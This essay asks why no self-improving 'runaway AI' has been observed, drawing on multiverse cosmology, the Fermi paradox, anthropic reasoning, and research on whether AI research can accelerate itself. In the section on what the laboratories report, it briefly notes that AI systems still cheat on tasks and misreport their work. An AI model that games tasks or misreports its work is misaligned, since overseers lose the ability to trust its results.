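# The Fermi paradox, the Great Filter and the multiverse: why no AI-driven intelligence explosion has been observed

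## What do the multiverse, the Fermi paradox and an intelligence explosion mean?

In a large enough reality, some civilisation should have built AI that improved itself until it far exceeded its makers and then spread through space. Astronomers have found no sign of such an AI, and as far as anyone knows none has reached Earth. This is an AI version of the Fermi paradox, the tension between the number of places where civilisations could arise and the lack of any sign of other civilisations. The puzzle looks harder if the universe we can see is only a small part of what exists, because such an AI could then have arisen in more places, although most of them may be too far away to affect us.

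### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, each gain speeding the next, until its abilities far exceed those of humans. The idea goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity (Good 1966, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Runaway AI is the AI that an intelligence explosion produces, whether or not its makers survive or control it.

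Good's argument is incomplete because, even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements could be small or slow. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10% more capable, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The improvements would never stop, yet no machine would ever be more than about 21% more capable than the first. An explosion requires percentage gains that hold steady or grow as the machines improve, and whether AI research works like that is an empirical question.

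If it does, people could observe an intelligence explosion in three places. On Earth, they would watch it happen as AI systems took over the work of improving AI and their abilities grew faster and faster, beyond those of their makers. AI that only helps engineers build its successor would not count as an explosion.

Astronomers almost certainly couldn't see an intelligence explosion itself, because telescopes can't detect a burst of progress inside a distant planet's computers. They could see only what the runaway AI did afterwards, and only if it worked on a huge scale. For example, if it built machinery around a star, the waste heat could be a technosignature, an astronomically detectable sign of technology.

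Runaway AI from elsewhere could also reach us as probes or as machinery that takes over the solar system. The lack of visible signs or visitors is therefore evidence about AI that spreads or builds on a vast scale, but only very weak evidence about AI that undergoes an intelligence explosion without doing either.

### Four kinds of multiverse

A multiverse, in the sense used here, is any reality larger than the region we can observe. The standard classification comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who first set it out in *Parallel Universes* (2003). Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, again sorted the proposals into four levels:

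- Level I is ordinary space beyond the reach of our telescopes. The laws of physics are the same there but matter started out in different arrangements, and if space is infinite, every possible arrangement occurs somewhere.
- Level II consists of pocket universes. A pocket universe is a region in which inflation, an extremely rapid stretching of space, has ended, surrounded by space that is still inflating; physical constants, types of particle and even the number of dimensions may differ from one pocket to the next.
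- Level III consists of quantum branches. If quantum mechanics holds without exception, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each on its own branch.
- Level IV contains all mathematical structures, on the hypothesis that each of them exists physically. Even the fundamental equations differ there.

The physicist Alan Guth prefers the name "pocket universe" to "bubble universe" because the regions need not be round. In *Inflation*, he explains why there should be so many of them. Inflating space decays into ordinary space, but in almost any workable model it expands faster than it decays. Inflation therefore ends in one patch after another but never everywhere, which leaves an infinite number of pockets.

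Even the Level I multiverse is disputed. Tegmark calls it uncontroversial because the standard cosmological model has infinite space filled fairly evenly with matter. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* is more cautious. To infer infinite space from what we see, we must assume that the smooth geometry around us continues indefinitely and that space does not close up on itself in some unusual shape, and no observation can establish both. Tegmark replies to such doubts that parallel universes are predictions of theories, which physicists can test by their other predictions. Physicists accept what general relativity implies about the inside of black holes on the same grounds. This is a fair defence of taking the multiverse seriously, but it makes the case for each level only as strong as the theory behind it, and Level IV has by far the weakest support.

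### The past light cone

Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can have affected us only if light from it has had time to reach us. All the places and times that meet this condition make up our past light cone. The name comes from the region's shape on a diagram with time running upwards and space running across, where it widens the further back one goes.

The Andromeda galaxy is visible to the naked eye but about 2.5 million light-years away. If runaway AI arose there one million years ago, nobody on Earth could know yet, because the event is outside our past light cone. If it arose three million years ago, its light could have reached us, but craft travelling at half the speed of light could not have, because they would need five million years.

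If we follow the light cone back to the beginning of the universe, we reach the particle horizon, which *The Evolution of Our Local Cosmic Domain* (2010) defines as the sphere of the most distant matter that could have influenced us by now. The universe is about 14 billion years old, but the horizon is much further away than 14 billion light-years because space has expanded while the light travelled. It is about 46 billion light-years away in today's distances, according to the figures in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013). The horizon is still growing, and by the same figures it will level off at about 63 billion light-years, again in today's distances, if the dark energy that accelerates the expansion keeps a constant density. In that case, the matter that can ever come into view is about two and a half times what lies within the horizon now.

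For natural processes, the region that matters is smaller than the light cone. Slow-moving matter and its gravity did most to shape our part of the universe, so *The Evolution of Our Local Cosmic Domain* draws an "effective horizon" around it. The light cone is the right boundary for runaway AI, which could exceed that limit by building craft that travel far faster than drifting gas or stars.

Runaway AI outside our past light cone cannot have left any trace here, so the fact that we haven't observed it needs no explanation. This includes AI that is too distant, AI that started too recently in nearby galaxies, and AI in other pocket universes. *Causal structures in cosmology* (2016) allows only one exception, a pocket universe that has collided with ours. Runaway AI inside the light cone could have been visible to our telescopes or reached Earth, so the lack of any sign of it is evidence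 against it.

Whether an empty sky is surprising depends on how often runaway AI starts in a given volume of space. An infinite multiverse does not by itself make it surprising. The visible universe contains about 5 × 10²² stars, according to *Observer selection effects*, a handout Anders Sandberg wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Suppose that one star in 10³⁰ gives rise to runaway AI. Infinite space, evenly filled with stars, would then contain infinitely many runaway AIs, but the chance of finding even one in the visible universe would be about 1 in 20 million.

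### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The paradox takes its name from a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues some version of "Where is everybody?" They understood that he meant extraterrestrials. Fermi never published on the subject, and a later critic, Robert Gray, thinks he was doubting that interstellar travel was feasible, not that aliens existed. Michael Hart set out the argument in detail in 1975. He started from the absence of visitors on Earth and considered four kinds of explanation: that space travel is infeasible, that aliens choose not to come, that they have not had time, or that they have already been here. Hart concluded that ours is the first civilisation in the Galaxy.

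The paradox starts from the number of stars in the Milky Way, which Sandberg puts at about 250 billion. If one star in a billion produced an intelligent species, there would have been about 250 such species, many with a head start on us of millions or even billions of years. Spreading across the disc of the Galaxy would take between 50 million and one billion years, even at fairly slow speeds. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so even a single species that kept expanding could have spread across it by now.

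The "one in a billion" figure is a guess, and it is the weak point of the argument. If the figure were one in 10¹⁵, the expected number of species in the Milky Way would fall to 0.00025 and the paradox would disappear, at least for our own galaxy. The estimates of travel times are much more reliable than the estimate of the number of travellers. The same holds for runaway AI, which needs only one starting point and could keep going after its makers had died out or lost interest.

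The Great Filter, named by the economist Robin Hanson, is whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter at a given site will give rise to a civilisation, or AI, that visibly spreads through space. The early filter is the part before humanity's present stage, and the late filter is the part after it.

### Observation selection

Distance limits our evidence about the universe, and so does the need for somebody to be there to gather it. Queues show how this second limit can mislead. Suppose a shopper picks at random between two queues on every visit, and one takes twice as long as the other. Sandberg calculates that the shopper spends two thirds of all waiting time in the slow queue. At a random moment of waiting, the shopper is therefore probably in the slow queue, and has no reason to suspect bad luck.

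An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because observers can gather it only where they exist. For example, anyone who asks how often intelligence arises lives on a planet where it did, whether the rate is one planet in ten or one in 10²². We therefore can't treat Earth as a planet drawn at random.

Philosophers have two main rules for deciding whether our own existence is evidence about how many civilisations there are, and the rules give different answers.

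Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, counting only observers who actually exist. People can define this class narrowly (humans, say) or widely (every conscious being). Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you give a hypothesis more weight in proportion to how many observers in your situation it implies.

In this example, two possible universes are equally likely to begin with. One contains a single civilisation like ours and the other contains 1,000. For simplicity, each civilisation counts as one observer.

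SIA multiplies each universe's starting probability by its number of civilisations like ours, which gives 0.5 × 1 for the sparse universe and 0.5 × 1,000 for the populous one. The populous universe is therefore 1,000 times more likely, with a probability of about 99.9%. SSA instead multiplies each starting probability by the chance that a random member of the reference class in that universe would be in our position. If the class contains only civilisations like ours, that chance is 100% in both universes, so the odds stay even.

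Suppose the populous universe also contains 9,000 civilisations unlike ours, perhaps because they have already spread among the stars, and that the reference class includes them. A random member of the class then has a one in ten chance of being in our position in the populous universe, but is certain to be in our position in the sparse one. SSA now favours the sparse universe by ten to one. SIA still favours the populous one by 1,000 to one, because it counts only civilisations in our situation. Anyone who uses SSA therefore has to defend their choice of reference class, because that choice can reverse the answer.

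The dispute directly affects how puzzling the Fermi paradox is. Someone who follows SIA starts out expecting many civilisations at our stage, so they have more to explain when none of them seems to have produced AI that spread.

Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. SIA has the awkward result that a philosopher could be almost certain of the more populous of two theories without any astronomical evidence. SSA supports the doomsday argument, according to which our early place in human history is a reason to expect few people after us. Sandberg finds serious problems with both rules. In an infinite multiverse, both also face the measure problem, which is the lack of an agreed way to assign probabilities when every kind of event happens infinitely often.

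## Must a multiverse contain runaway AI?

If reality is infinite, a short argument leads to the conclusion that runaway AI exists in it:

1. There are infinitely many regions the size of our visible universe.
2. Each region has at least some fixed chance p, greater than zero, of producing runaway AI.
3. What happens in one region is sufficiently independent of what happens in the others.
4. Runaway AI therefore arises in infinitely many regions.

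The chance that a given region produces no runaway AI is at most 1 − p, so the chance that none of N independent regions produces any is at most (1 − p)ᴺ. For any fixed p above zero, this falls towards zero as N grows. In the earlier example, one star in 10³⁰ gives rise to runaway AI, so p is about 1 in 20 million for a region the size of the visible universe. Among 20 million such regions, the chance of no runaway AI is still about 37%. Among 200 million it is about 1 in 22,000, and among a billion it is about 2 × 10⁻²².

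With infinitely many regions, the chance that none contains runaway AI is exactly zero. The chance that only finitely many do is also zero, because infinitely many regions would remain after the last one that did. An outcome with probability zero can still be possible, however. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* allows that an infinite universe could contain only a finite number of regions with a certain history, much as a fair coin could land heads for ever.

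It matters that p is fixed. Suppose p were 1/4 in one region, 1/8 in the next, 1/16 in the one after that, and so on. Every region would have a non-zero chance, yet the expected number of successes across all regions would be only one half. This could matter for a collection of pocket universes with different physical constants, but it is not a serious worry within ordinary space, where the laws are the same everywhere and the starting conditions are similar.

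### Finitely many histories in infinitely many regions

In 2001 the cosmologists Garriga and Vilenkin argued in *Many worlds in one* for the stronger claim that our own history repeats exactly. The regions they considered are the size of our past light cone, traced back to when the universe became transparent.

Garriga and Vilenkin first argue that only a finite number of histories can unfold in such a region. A history can be described by dividing the region into small cells of space and time and recording the energy, momentum and other quantities in each cell, rounded to the nearest step. Quantum mechanics limits how small the cells and steps can be, unlike classical physics, which would allow infinitely many histories. The limit arises because histories that differ too finely interfere with each other and no longer have separate probabilities. A finite region therefore has a finite number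 of cells, and if the quantities in each cell are bounded, the number of histories is finite too. They put the upper limit at a number with roughly 10²⁴⁴ digits, and think the true figure is far smaller.

Gravity complicates the argument because matter that collapses into a black hole can become denser without limit. Garriga and Vilenkin therefore put all extreme densities into one category, because they argue that no observer could tell such histories apart. They also appeal to a conjectured limit on the entropy of a finite region, which would make the number of histories finite without reference to observers.

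Inflation produces infinitely many regions because each pocket universe it leaves behind is infinite on the inside. Every history that the conservation laws permit has a nonzero probability, so each one, including ours, occurs in infinitely many regions. Garriga and Vilenkin call their argument "far from being a rigorous proof" but think it makes the conclusion plausible.

*About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013) sets out the assumptions behind the argument that histories repeat: infinite, uniform space, a finite number of cells in each region, and finite energy. The argument for runaway AI somewhere in the multiverse doesn't need the last two, because it doesn't require an exact copy of anything. An enormous variety of histories would count as producing runaway AI, and only their combined probability has to be above zero. In 1979, before inflationary theory, Ellis and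 Brundrit argued that an infinite and roughly uniform universe should contain histories very similar to ours. Someone who rejects the finite count of histories can therefore still accept that runaway AI exists somewhere.

### How far away is "somewhere"?

Tegmark estimated that the nearest identical copy of you would be about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away, a distance written as a 1 followed by 10²⁹ zeros. The distance to the edge of the visible universe, in metres, has only 26 zeros. A region identical to our whole visible universe would be about 10 to the power of 10¹¹⁵ metres away.

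The larger figure comes from counting arrangements of matter. Tegmark calculated that a volume the size of the visible universe has room for about 10¹¹⁵ protons at temperatures up to 100 million degrees. Each slot can be full or empty, so there are 2 to the power of 10¹¹⁵ possible arrangements, and we should expect to search about that many volumes before finding a match. The distance scales with the cube root of the volume searched, but with numbers this large, taking a cube root or switching from metres to light-years hardly changes the answer.

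Tegmark thinks your nearest copy is probably much closer than his estimate. Planets form and life evolves by the same processes everywhere, so people are far more common than they would be if particles were arranged at random. Runaway AI would also arise through these processes, so the distance to the nearest example depends on how often civilisations build it.

The existence argument does not imply that any runaway AI is close enough for us to observe. In the example with p at 1 in 20 million, a sphere would need a radius of about 12 trillion light-years to contain one runaway AI on average, which is about 200 times as far as anything that will ever come into view. If p were 10⁻³⁰⁰, the radius would be more than 10⁹⁰ times larger again. If p were 99%, almost every region would have its own runaway AI. Infinite space would contain infinitely many runaway AIs in all three cases, which is one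 reason the measure problem is hard. Our not having observed one therefore does not refute the existence argument.

### Where the argument could fail

Nobody has observed an infinite number of regions. Guth accepts that we cannot see other pocket universes. He infers them from inflation, and he considers the evidence for inflation very solid. Among other things, inflation explains why the background radiation from the early universe is uniform to one part in 100,000 and why space is so close to flat, although flat space need not be infinite. But Guth also describes inflation as a class of theories rather than a single theory, so evidence that some form of inflation happened is weaker evidence that inflation never ends.

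A finite universe might also contain runaway AI, if it had many more than 1/p regions. Guth's account requires inflation to have stretched space by a factor of about 2.7 at least 65 times, and it could have continued for much longer. A hundred further stretches would make the volume about 10¹³⁰ times larger. That would make runaway AI practically certain if p were 1 in 20 million, but very unlikely if p were 10⁻²⁰⁰. In an infinite universe, we would only need to know that p is above zero.

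The regions must also contain matter. Tegmark considers an "island universe", in which space is infinite but all the galaxies lie in one finite part of it, so nearly every region is empty. Surveys are evidence against this, because the amount of matter varies by only about 1% between spheres with a radius of a billion light-years, and by even less on larger scales. But we have to assume that this uniformity continues beyond the horizon.

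Independence is easier to defend. Garriga and Vilenkin expect some correlation between neighbouring regions, because the largest ripples in the early universe spanned more than one region. We can avoid this correlation by counting only regions that are far apart, which would still leave infinitely many.

The most serious doubt is whether p is above zero. "Everything happens" holds only for what the laws of physics permit. An infinite universe with our laws contains no AI that travels faster than light, just as an infinite list of even numbers contains no odd ones. Our existence proves that those laws permit a civilisation like ours, but we have no such proof for runaway AI because nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. The best available evidence on whether it is possible comes from AI research on Earth.

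### Can AI research speed itself up?

Good's argument left open how fast the improvements would come. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing hardware.

In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster, but each improvement takes more work as researchers use up the easy ideas. Progress accelerates only if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. Economists have found that past discoveries alone fall well short of this threshold in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI research could be different because AI can do some of the research itself.

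Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. By their estimates, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If each point made AI research about 15% more productive, those 4.5 points would roughly double research output, just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. Above 15%, each doubling would come sooner than the one before.

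They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey during this period, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required at least a ninefold gain.

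This estimate is rough and probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely an overestimate, and a faster engineer does not speed up all research by the same factor. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains between 1.4-fold and twofold. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. But the effect of each point seems to be growing, so an average over 16 points may understate what the latest models contribute. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

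Chan, Winter and colleagues take the possibility even more seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which appeared in late September 2026. Its authors include the modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that AI has not yet made research productive enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent evidence on that point.

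Their main argument is about what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. It depends on a number r, which compares the growth of the AI workforce with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates from the history of three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held back the research, progress would be ten times faster than it is now within about 18 months.

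Neither condition is certain to hold. The historical data are sparse and describe research by people, not by AI. Cunningham and colleagues put a closely related quantity at about 1, which is the boundary. A lack of computing power might also slow research. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider this question open.

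The time each round of improvement takes is a further limit. The largest training runs now last three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that AI ability could head towards infinity by a fixed date only if the time per round shrank rapidly towards zero, which Ord thinks highly unlikely. But an explosion, as defined here, doesn't have to be infinite. Suppose a system's ability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current ability. Its ability would rise to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. At three months per round, those five rounds would take 15 months. Ord's result therefore rules out very little that matters for runaway AI.

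### What the laboratories report

Chan and colleagues also collect figures from the companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also says AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reports that almost every part of the company uses AI assistance.

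These figures show that AI is taking over more of the work, but not that progress is accelerating because of it. A company could automate all its coding and still have to wait for experiments to finish. The figures also come from firms with a commercial interest in impressive numbers, and outsiders cannot check most of them. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems still cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and that GPT-6 fails at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

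Even an accurate measure of how fast AI is improving would not settle whether the improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with a "reproduction number" like that of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to sustain the process. In this model, AI research can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and it can also advance rapidly for other reasons without ever reaching 1.

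Sceptics have a more ordinary explanation for what the laboratories are seeing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes their view that AI tools that people direct are like modern programming languages, which replaced machine code, or spreadsheets, which replaced paper. Both made people more productive without setting off an intelligence explosion.

The acceleration could also be real but limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so AI can at most double its speed. Progress would then surge, then stall until AI could improve the other parts too. AI might also become very good at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as mathematics and coding, without getting much better at anything else. Such an AI would probably struggle to build and run an industry in space.

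### Could p still be zero?

The best available estimate is that AI research on Earth is not yet accelerating under its own power, which supports the sceptics about the present. It does not show that p is zero, because many of the obstacles are particular to our time and place. In the first three months of 2026, for example, local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects. Another civilisation might have more computing power or more patience, and even a tiny chance of success is enough for the argument.

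For p to be zero, some obstacle would have to stop every civilisation and every possible design. The most plausible candidate is diminishing returns, which would be enough if the difficulty of finding new ideas always grew faster than AI's ability to find them. The estimates of r do not support this, although they are too uncertain to exclude it. A physical limit on intelligence would also make p zero, but only if it were not far above human ability. That seems unlikely, because AI systems already outperform human experts on some research problems. Even if explosions were impossible, a civilisation might reach similar abilities slowly, and its AI could spread through space just as well.

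The laws of physics therefore probably permit runaway AI, but an infinite universe would not make this certain. The laws are the same in every region, so if they forbid runaway AI here, they forbid it everywhere. Someone who is 90% sure that these laws permit runaway AI, and 80% sure that space is infinite and evenly filled with matter, should be about 72% sure that infinitely many runaway AIs exist.

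## Could runaway AI in another universe reach ours?

If an infinite reality contains runaway AI, most of it is too far away to leave any trace here. That explanation would fail if something could cross between universes. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf considers this possibility in *Does a Multiverse Fermi Paradox Disprove the Multiverse?*, a light-hearted Scientific American blog post with a serious argument. He supposes that the most generous ideas about the multiverse are right, so that anything that can happen does happen, an enormous number of times. Some beings somewhere should then be able to move between universes. Our physics makes that look difficult, but the physics of many other universes might allow it. Yet we have no hard evidence that anyone has ever visited us from another reality.

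Scharf gives four possible answers and objects to all but the last:

- Travel between universes is impossible or very difficult. But it should not be impossible everywhere.
- Nobody who could travel wants to. But in a large enough multiverse, somebody would.
- We are the only life in any universe. But a multiverse should contain other life.
- There is no multiverse.

Scharf has living travellers in mind. The argument is stronger for runaway AI, which could copy itself in every universe it reached.

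An older version of the argument concerns quantum branches. May (2002), in *Many Worlds Version of Fermi Paradox*, argued that if branches could communicate, some would have vast computing power, and somebody in them would have contacted or colonised us. He concluded that other branches may exist but that nobody can reach them. The computer scientist Hal Finney suggested that travellers might need a receiver at the other end, which we have not built yet. May (2003), in *Many Fermis Revisited*, replied that some other civilisation in our universe would have built one billions of years ago and been transformed by the knowledge it gained. As May accepted, this reply works only if there are other civilisations near enough to matter. If travellers need a receiver, other universes add nothing to the ordinary Fermi paradox until somebody in our universe builds one.

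A commenter in the online discussion *If there IS alien super-inteligence in our own galaxy* suggested that an AI might find it easier to spread across universes than across space. It would then take over very little of any one universe, including ours, which would explain why we see no sign of it. The reply was that this would make the Fermi paradox worse. If AI could arrive from other universes, it could have started in far more places than the stars in our past light cone, so we might expect visitors even if runaway AI were extremely rare. But the reply assumes that AI can enter our universe and would come here often enough for us to expect a visit.

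### Which laws have to permit the journey?

The weakest step in Scharf's argument is the inference from "some universe permits travel" to "somebody could travel here". A journey between universes has to be possible under the laws of both. If our laws allow nothing to arrive from outside, nobody can reach us, however many other universes have laws that allow travellers to leave.

The principle that anything possible happens cannot fill this gap. Suppose it implied both that one universe contains a traveller who visits every other universe and that another universe is impossible to enter. Each sounds possible on its own, but they cannot both be true. The principle must therefore apply only to what happens within each universe, not to travel between them.

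Even if our universe's laws permitted arrivals, infinitely many travellers would not have to visit every universe. If we numbered the universes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each sent one traveller to the universe with twice its number, there would be infinitely many travellers, but none would reach an odd-numbered universe.

The chance that a universe receives no visits depends on the average number of visits per universe. If visits happen at random, about 99% of universes receive none when the average is 0.01, but only about one in 22,000 when it is 10. We can't infer the average from the claim that infinitely many travellers exist, and in an infinite multiverse the measure problem makes it hard even to define an average.

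AI that copied itself from universe to universe would raise the average, but new universes might appear faster than it could spread. May suggested this might happen with quantum branches. If the number of universes containing the AI grew tenfold while the total number grew a hundredfold, the share containing the AI would fall to a tenth of what it was.

### What keeps universes apart?

The barrier depends on the kind of multiverse. For regions of ordinary space beyond our horizon, the barrier is distance. Tegmark notes that if the expansion of space keeps accelerating, these regions will stay separate for ever, because the space between them will stretch faster than light can cross it. If the expansion slowed enough, a traveller could eventually reach any of them.

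Space that is still inflating separates pocket universes. Tegmark describes other pockets as "more than infinitely far away" because someone who travelled towards one at the speed of light for ever would never arrive, as new space appears in between faster than the traveller can cross it. A better engine would not help unless it could somehow get around the speed of light.

Quantum branches describe the same places, so distance doesn't separate them. They can't affect each other because quantum mechanics is linear. If the total state is the sum of two branches, A and B, a linear law turns it into the sum of A′ and B′, where A′ depends only on A. Branch A therefore develops the same way whatever an AI does in branch B.

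The two parts can still interfere if they return to exactly the same arrangement of particles, as they do in experiments with single atoms. For anything as large as a person or a computer, a process called decoherence makes this practically impossible. Air molecules and light bounce off the object and carry away records of its position, and interference would require undoing every record. In the framework of *Unitarity and Causality in Generalized Quantum Mechanics for Non-Chronal Spacetimes*, decoherence guarantees that probabilities in one branch do not depend on what happens in another.

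In the most speculative kind of multiverse, each universe is a different mathematical structure, and the structures have no space or time in common. "Near", "later" and "cause" have meaning only within a structure. If two structures could affect each other, a complete mathematical description would have to include that influence, and the two would be parts of one larger structure. An AI in a different structure therefore could not reach our universe.

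### Universes a millimetre away

Braneworld theories come closer to what Scharf's argument requires. They describe our universe as a three-dimensional sheet, or brane, in a space with at least one more dimension. Matter and light stay on the brane, but gravity can leave it. Other branes could hold their own universes. *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World Cosmologies* (Gato-Rivera, 2006) notes that some could be less than a millimetre from ours.

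Gato-Rivera argues that an infinite inflating universe makes no difference to the Fermi paradox, because only civilisations in our own galaxy are close enough to visit us. Her limit is too strict for runaway AI, which could have had billions of years to cross between galaxies, but she is right that infinite space puts no more civilisations within reach of us. Branes could bring more within reach. If some nearby branes had the same physical laws as ours, advanced civilisations might find it easier to jump to a parallel galaxy than to cross their own.

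Gato-Rivera suggests that matter from a brane with different physical laws might interact with ours only through gravity. Visitors made of it could pass straight through the Earth and notice only a pull towards its centre, and we could not see them. An AI made of such matter could not dismantle our planets, so intact planets would not be evidence of its absence.

According to Gato-Rivera, the physicist Cumrun Vafa suggested that the absence of aliens could be the first evidence for branes, because advanced civilisations might all have moved to better universes. This would explain their absence only if they all left and none sent anything back.

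Braneworlds would therefore strengthen the paradox only if nearby branes exist, produce runaway AI and allow matter to cross. Nobody has so far found evidence of the extra dimensions, including at the Large Hadron Collider, which Gato-Rivera expected to look for them. In these theories, ordinary matter also stays on its brane, so a traveller would need some unknown way to detach it.

### Collisions between pocket universes

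Pocket universes can make contact naturally by colliding, if they form close enough together that the inflating space between them doesn't carry them apart first. According to *Forecasting constraints from the cosmic microwave background on eternal inflation* (Feeney, Elsner and colleagues, 2015), a collision would affect only part of our pocket, and the boundary of that part would appear on the sky as the edge of a disc. Inside the disc, the cosmic microwave background (radiation left over from the early universe) would have a slightly different temperature and polarisation than we would otherwise expect.

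Cosmologists have looked for such discs. *First Observational Tests of Eternal Inflation* (2010) reports a search of seven years of data from the WMAP satellite. The search found no reason to add collisions to the standard cosmological model, and it put the average number of detectable collisions over the whole sky below 1.6, at 68% confidence. Osborne (2013), in *Collisions with other Universes*, searched the same data with a statistically optimal method and concluded that better temperature measurements would not improve the result. Feeney and colleagues agreed about temperature, but calculated that polarisation measurements would make collisions about 30% easier to detect, and that data from the later Planck satellite would come close to the best that any such map could achieve.

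*Eternal inflation bubble collision signature on CMB remote dipole and quadrupole fields* (2025) proposes another method, which uses light scattered by distant matter to work out how the microwave background looks from elsewhere in the universe. Combined with a large galaxy survey, this could tighten the limits on bubble collisions about tenfold.

These searches do not rule out a past collision between our pocket and another. Inflation inside our pocket would have stretched and weakened any mark a collision left, and enough inflation would have made it invisible. Some collisions may also leave nobody to see them. *Cosmology using numerical relativity* (2024) reviews simulations showing that, in certain models, a collision can disrupt the inflation inside a pocket.

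A detected collision would be strong evidence for other pocket universes, but it would not mean AI could reach us from one. The microwave background dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, before stars or planets formed, so any mark on it comes from a time before life. An AI that arose in the other pocket billions of years later would have to cross a distance greater than the radius of the visible universe. If the two pockets had different physics, its machinery might also fall apart when it entered ours.

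### Vacuum decay, wormholes and laboratory universes

Vacuum decay could destroy our universe but could hardly bring anyone into it. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a tiny region could drop to a lower one and then grow at almost the speed of light. Particles and forces would be different inside, so neither our atoms nor any machine built from them would survive. If an AI in another pocket triggered such a decay, the growing region, like a traveller, could not cross the inflating space between that pocket and ours. Only a pocket that had already collided with ours could spread into it this way. Light from the decay would arrive just ahead of the destruction, so the fact that we have never seen one coming does not mean that none is on its way.

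Wormholes are hypothetical tunnels through space, permitted by general relativity, that might connect separate universes. In 1988, the physicists Michael Morris and Kip Thorne worked out the conditions for travelling through one safely, including something with negative energy to keep the tunnel from collapsing. Quantum effects can produce negative energy, but only in tiny amounts as far as anyone knows. A wormhole would also need an opening in our universe, and general relativity doesn't explain how an AI elsewhere could make one here. Gato-Rivera doubts that wormholes would be useful even for travel between galaxies.

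An AI might instead create a new universe. In 1987, Edward Farhi and Alan Guth examined whether someone could do this in a laboratory by forcing a small region into the high-energy state that drives inflation. The region would expand into new space of its own, rather than into the laboratory, and soon lose its connection to our universe. From outside, it would look like a black hole. Farhi and Guth found that, without quantum effects, the region would have to begin as a singularity, a point of infinite density, which nobody could make in a laboratory. They later worked with Jemal Guven on whether quantum tunnelling could avoid this, and physicists have not settled the matter.

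If the method did work, it would create universes but no routes between them. An AI could have created our universe, but it could not have entered it or sent anything into it after the connection broke. At most, it might have influenced the conditions in which our universe began.

The physicist Lee Smolin hypothesized that each black hole produces a daughter universe with slightly different physical constants. In *Are We Alone in the Multiverse?*, Vaidya (2007) asks why nobody has visited us if many of these universes support life. He answers that every universe suitable for life would have the same vast distances and the same speed limit as ours, which would make contact difficult everywhere. This is a weak answer for runaway AI, which would have time to cross a galaxy even in slow craft. A better answer is that anything that falls into a black hole is heading for extreme density, so an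 AI that tried to enter a daughter universe this way would probably arrive as hot, formless matter.

### Could quantum branches communicate?

Contact between quantum branches would be possible if quantum mechanics were slightly non-linear. In 1991, the physicist Joseph Polchinski found that a non-linear version proposed by Steven Weinberg would allow an "Everett phone", named after Hugh Everett, who introduced the many-worlds interpretation. Suppose an experimenter measures the spin of an ion. In the branch where the result is "down", she either flips the spin or leaves it alone. In the branch where it is "up", she does nothing and measures the ion again later. Under Weinberg's theory, the odds for that later measurement depend on what she did in the "down" branch, so she can send a message to herself in the "up" branch by choosing whether to flip the spin.

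Melnychuk, Giaccone and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, used radio equipment to test for a similar effect. A quantum processor generated random bits, so on the many-worlds view each bit was 1 in one branch and 0 in another. When the bit was 1, a computer switched on a powerful radio source. When it was 0, the source stayed off, and they used a very sensitive detector, cooled to about 2 degrees above absolute zero, to look for a signal leaking from the branch where the source was on. As a control, they used ordinary random bits from a computer program.

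They found no excess signal. The result limits ε, a measure of how strongly electromagnetic fields could leak between branches, to about 1.15 × 10⁻¹² at 90% confidence. This is about 40 times tighter than the previous limit of 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹.

In this type of theory, a leak is also weaker when the sending branch has a smaller share of the total quantum state. Suppose an AI applied a billion volts to a device in a branch with one ten-billionth of the total. If we take the experimental limit at face value, at most about a tenth of a trillionth of a volt would leak into our branch.

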